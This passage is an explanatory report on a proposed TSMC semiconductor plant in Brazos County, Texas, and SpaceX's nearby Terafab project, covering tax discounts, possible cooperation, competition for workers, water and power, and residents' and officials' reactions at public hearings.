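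In the tax filings, Terafab AI, which applied for the discounts, says each of the four phases could make chips without the others, so the company could stop after the first and still have a working factory.

Terafab is further along than the TSMC proposal. Some residents told ABC13 in August that buyers had already acquired their homes to make way for it. By then, the governor had also announced a $30 million state grant. ABC13 put the project's cost at $16.8 billion, far below the $55 billion reported for the initial buildout, so the figure may cover only part of the first phase. *SpaceX Terafab representatives answer questions at Grimes County Commissioners Court* (Graves, 2026) reported the same week that the school tax agreements were active, less than a month after the school boards first approved them.

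Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) reports that in October Wei mentioned a possible collaboration with Terafab. This could suit both sides, because Musk's companies would buy a great many chips but have never run an advanced fab, while TSMC runs more of them than anyone else. But Wei and Musk each insist on running the plant, and Intel, a competitor of TSMC, also expects to do some of the manufacturing. TSMC guards its process recipes closely and would be unlikely to want to use them in a building it shared with Intel.

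An ordinary foundry order seems more likely than a joint factory. TSMC could make chips for Musk's companies in Brazos County, Phoenix or Taiwan without giving up any control. Both companies may have wanted a large, cheap site near Texas A&M and Houston, so the closeness of the two projects is not evidence of a deal.

The projects could still benefit each other by sharing suppliers. Fabs use huge amounts of nitrogen, which gas companies separate from air in expensive plants. One such plant could serve both sites, as could a chemical warehouse or a shop that cleans machine parts. Equipment makers also need repair crews close to their customers. Samsung's plant in Taylor is also within reach, so a supplier that moved to the area could hope for three large customers and would depend less on any one of them going ahead.

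Competition between TSMC and Terafab would be worst during construction. In the state's tax model, the 50% discounts for TSMC's project and Terafab's second phase both start in 2032, so builders would be finishing both projects around 2031. Both would need cleanroom electricians and pipefitters at the same time, as well as large transformers and extreme ultraviolet scanners, which are already scarce. Wages would rise, and a company that fell behind could lose crews to the other site. Once the fabs opened, the companies would also compete for experienced technicians, who could change employers without moving house.

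The TSMC plant and SpaceX's Terafab would compete less for water and power if SpaceX keeps its promises. SpaceX says Terafab will generate its own electricity and take its water from the reservoir, according to Strategic Partnerships. Terafab would then draw no water from the local aquifer and need less power from the grid. Its employees and their families would still need water at home, and many would probably live in Bryan or College Station.

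### What residents and officials have said

The TSMC proposal had been public for less than two weeks by early December, so there is little evidence yet of what people in Brazos County think of it. KXXV's *Town hall set as Brazos County considers potential TSMC chip facility* (2026) reported plans for a town hall on November 25, two days after the news broke. The station's first report stressed the billions of dollars and thousands of jobs the plant could bring, and by December 4 its coverage had turned to groundwater.

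Local leaders had been hoping for a project like this for some time. Susan Davenport, president of the Greater Brazos Partnership, an economic development group, told the Texas Tribune in 2025 that the region was pursuing semiconductors, nuclear energy and aerospace, and that these industries depend on local water. Bobby Gutierrez, mayor of Bryan, said the Upwell pipeline "basically stops all the economic development we have". Both were arguing against exporting water, so they can consistently welcome a factory that uses far less water than the pipeline would and employs people nearby. But the cities have told a court that the area's supply is at risk, so they will have to explain to residents why it can support a chip campus.

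College Station residents have opposed a large electricity user before. Obi's *Community Voices Opposition to Data Mining Facility in College Station* describes a restaurant full of people who objected to a proposed data facility in September 2025. They worried about noise, the environment and whether the city's grid could handle the load. That week, the city council refused to sell the developer the land. This opposition is probably why Brazos County quickly pointed out that TSMC wants to build a factory, not a data center.

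In Grimes County, many people who spoke about Terafab opposed it. Reuters' *SpaceX wins Texas county tax incentives for Terafab chip project* (2026) describes "fierce opposition" at the June 3 hearing from residents who feared that the project would strain local resources and change a rural community. At an earlier meeting, covered in KXXV's *Grimes County commissioners hear public comment on SpaceX Terefab*, Jodi Pistler spoke of traffic, worn-out roads and the water supply, and said SpaceX should get no tax break. Chandler Salome was mainly worried that small volunteer fire departments lacked the training and equipment for an industrial accident.

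Others objected to how officials had handled the project. Marie Egyed, representing Grimes County Citizens for Responsible Development, warned commissioners of "distrust, backlash and possible future litigation", according to The American Bazaar. WTAW's *Space X Proposed Project At Gibbons Creek Lake Generates Opposing Comments* (2026) reports that at the May 6 meeting, commissioners listened to the public, did not reply, and then met privately with their lawyer. They may have had good legal reasons, but this is unlikely to have reassured people who already thought the decision was made.

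Terafab also has supporters. Shawn Pulkkinen told the commissioners that the country needs to make its own chips for national security, an argument that applies equally to TSMC. But he didn't believe the promise of 5,000 jobs, and he wanted the county to negotiate the best deal it could. His doubt was reasonable, since other accounts put the number at either about 1,800 or more than 3,000, and the Texas Comptroller lists a minimum of only ten jobs for the fourth phase.

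None of this shows what most people in Grimes County think. Bobby Williams, who grew up there, told ABC13 that he thought the majority were against the project, and Uko reports majority opposition as a fact, but no poll has been made public. The county has about 29,000 residents, so even 300 people at a hearing would be only about 1%. People who expect to lose something are also more likely to attend than people who are mildly pleased about new jobs.

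Samsung's project in Taylor had a friendlier reception. Community Impact (2021) described mostly positive comments at a joint city and county meeting in September 2021, in a hall that was about half full. Samsung had already run a fab in nearby Austin for more than twenty years, and the rush to build AI data centers had not yet made rural Texans wary of large industrial projects. TSMC's case lies between the two. Brazos County is much more urban than Grimes County and has a university that would benefit, but its residents have watched the Terafab dispute next door.

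Opposition in Grimes County did not stop the tax breaks, but it may have influenced what SpaceX offered. The company promised to use reservoir water and to keep fire and medical teams on the site, which addresses two of the main complaints. Brazos County residents could press TSMC for similar commitments, such as a minimum recycling rate or a limit on pumping. The school board's hearing on December 10 is a poor place to get them, because the hearing is about a tax agreement. The groundwater district regulates pumping, but its manager says it must approve any landowner who follows the rules. The county has more room to bargain if TSMC wants a tax discount, as does the city if TSMC wants water lines.
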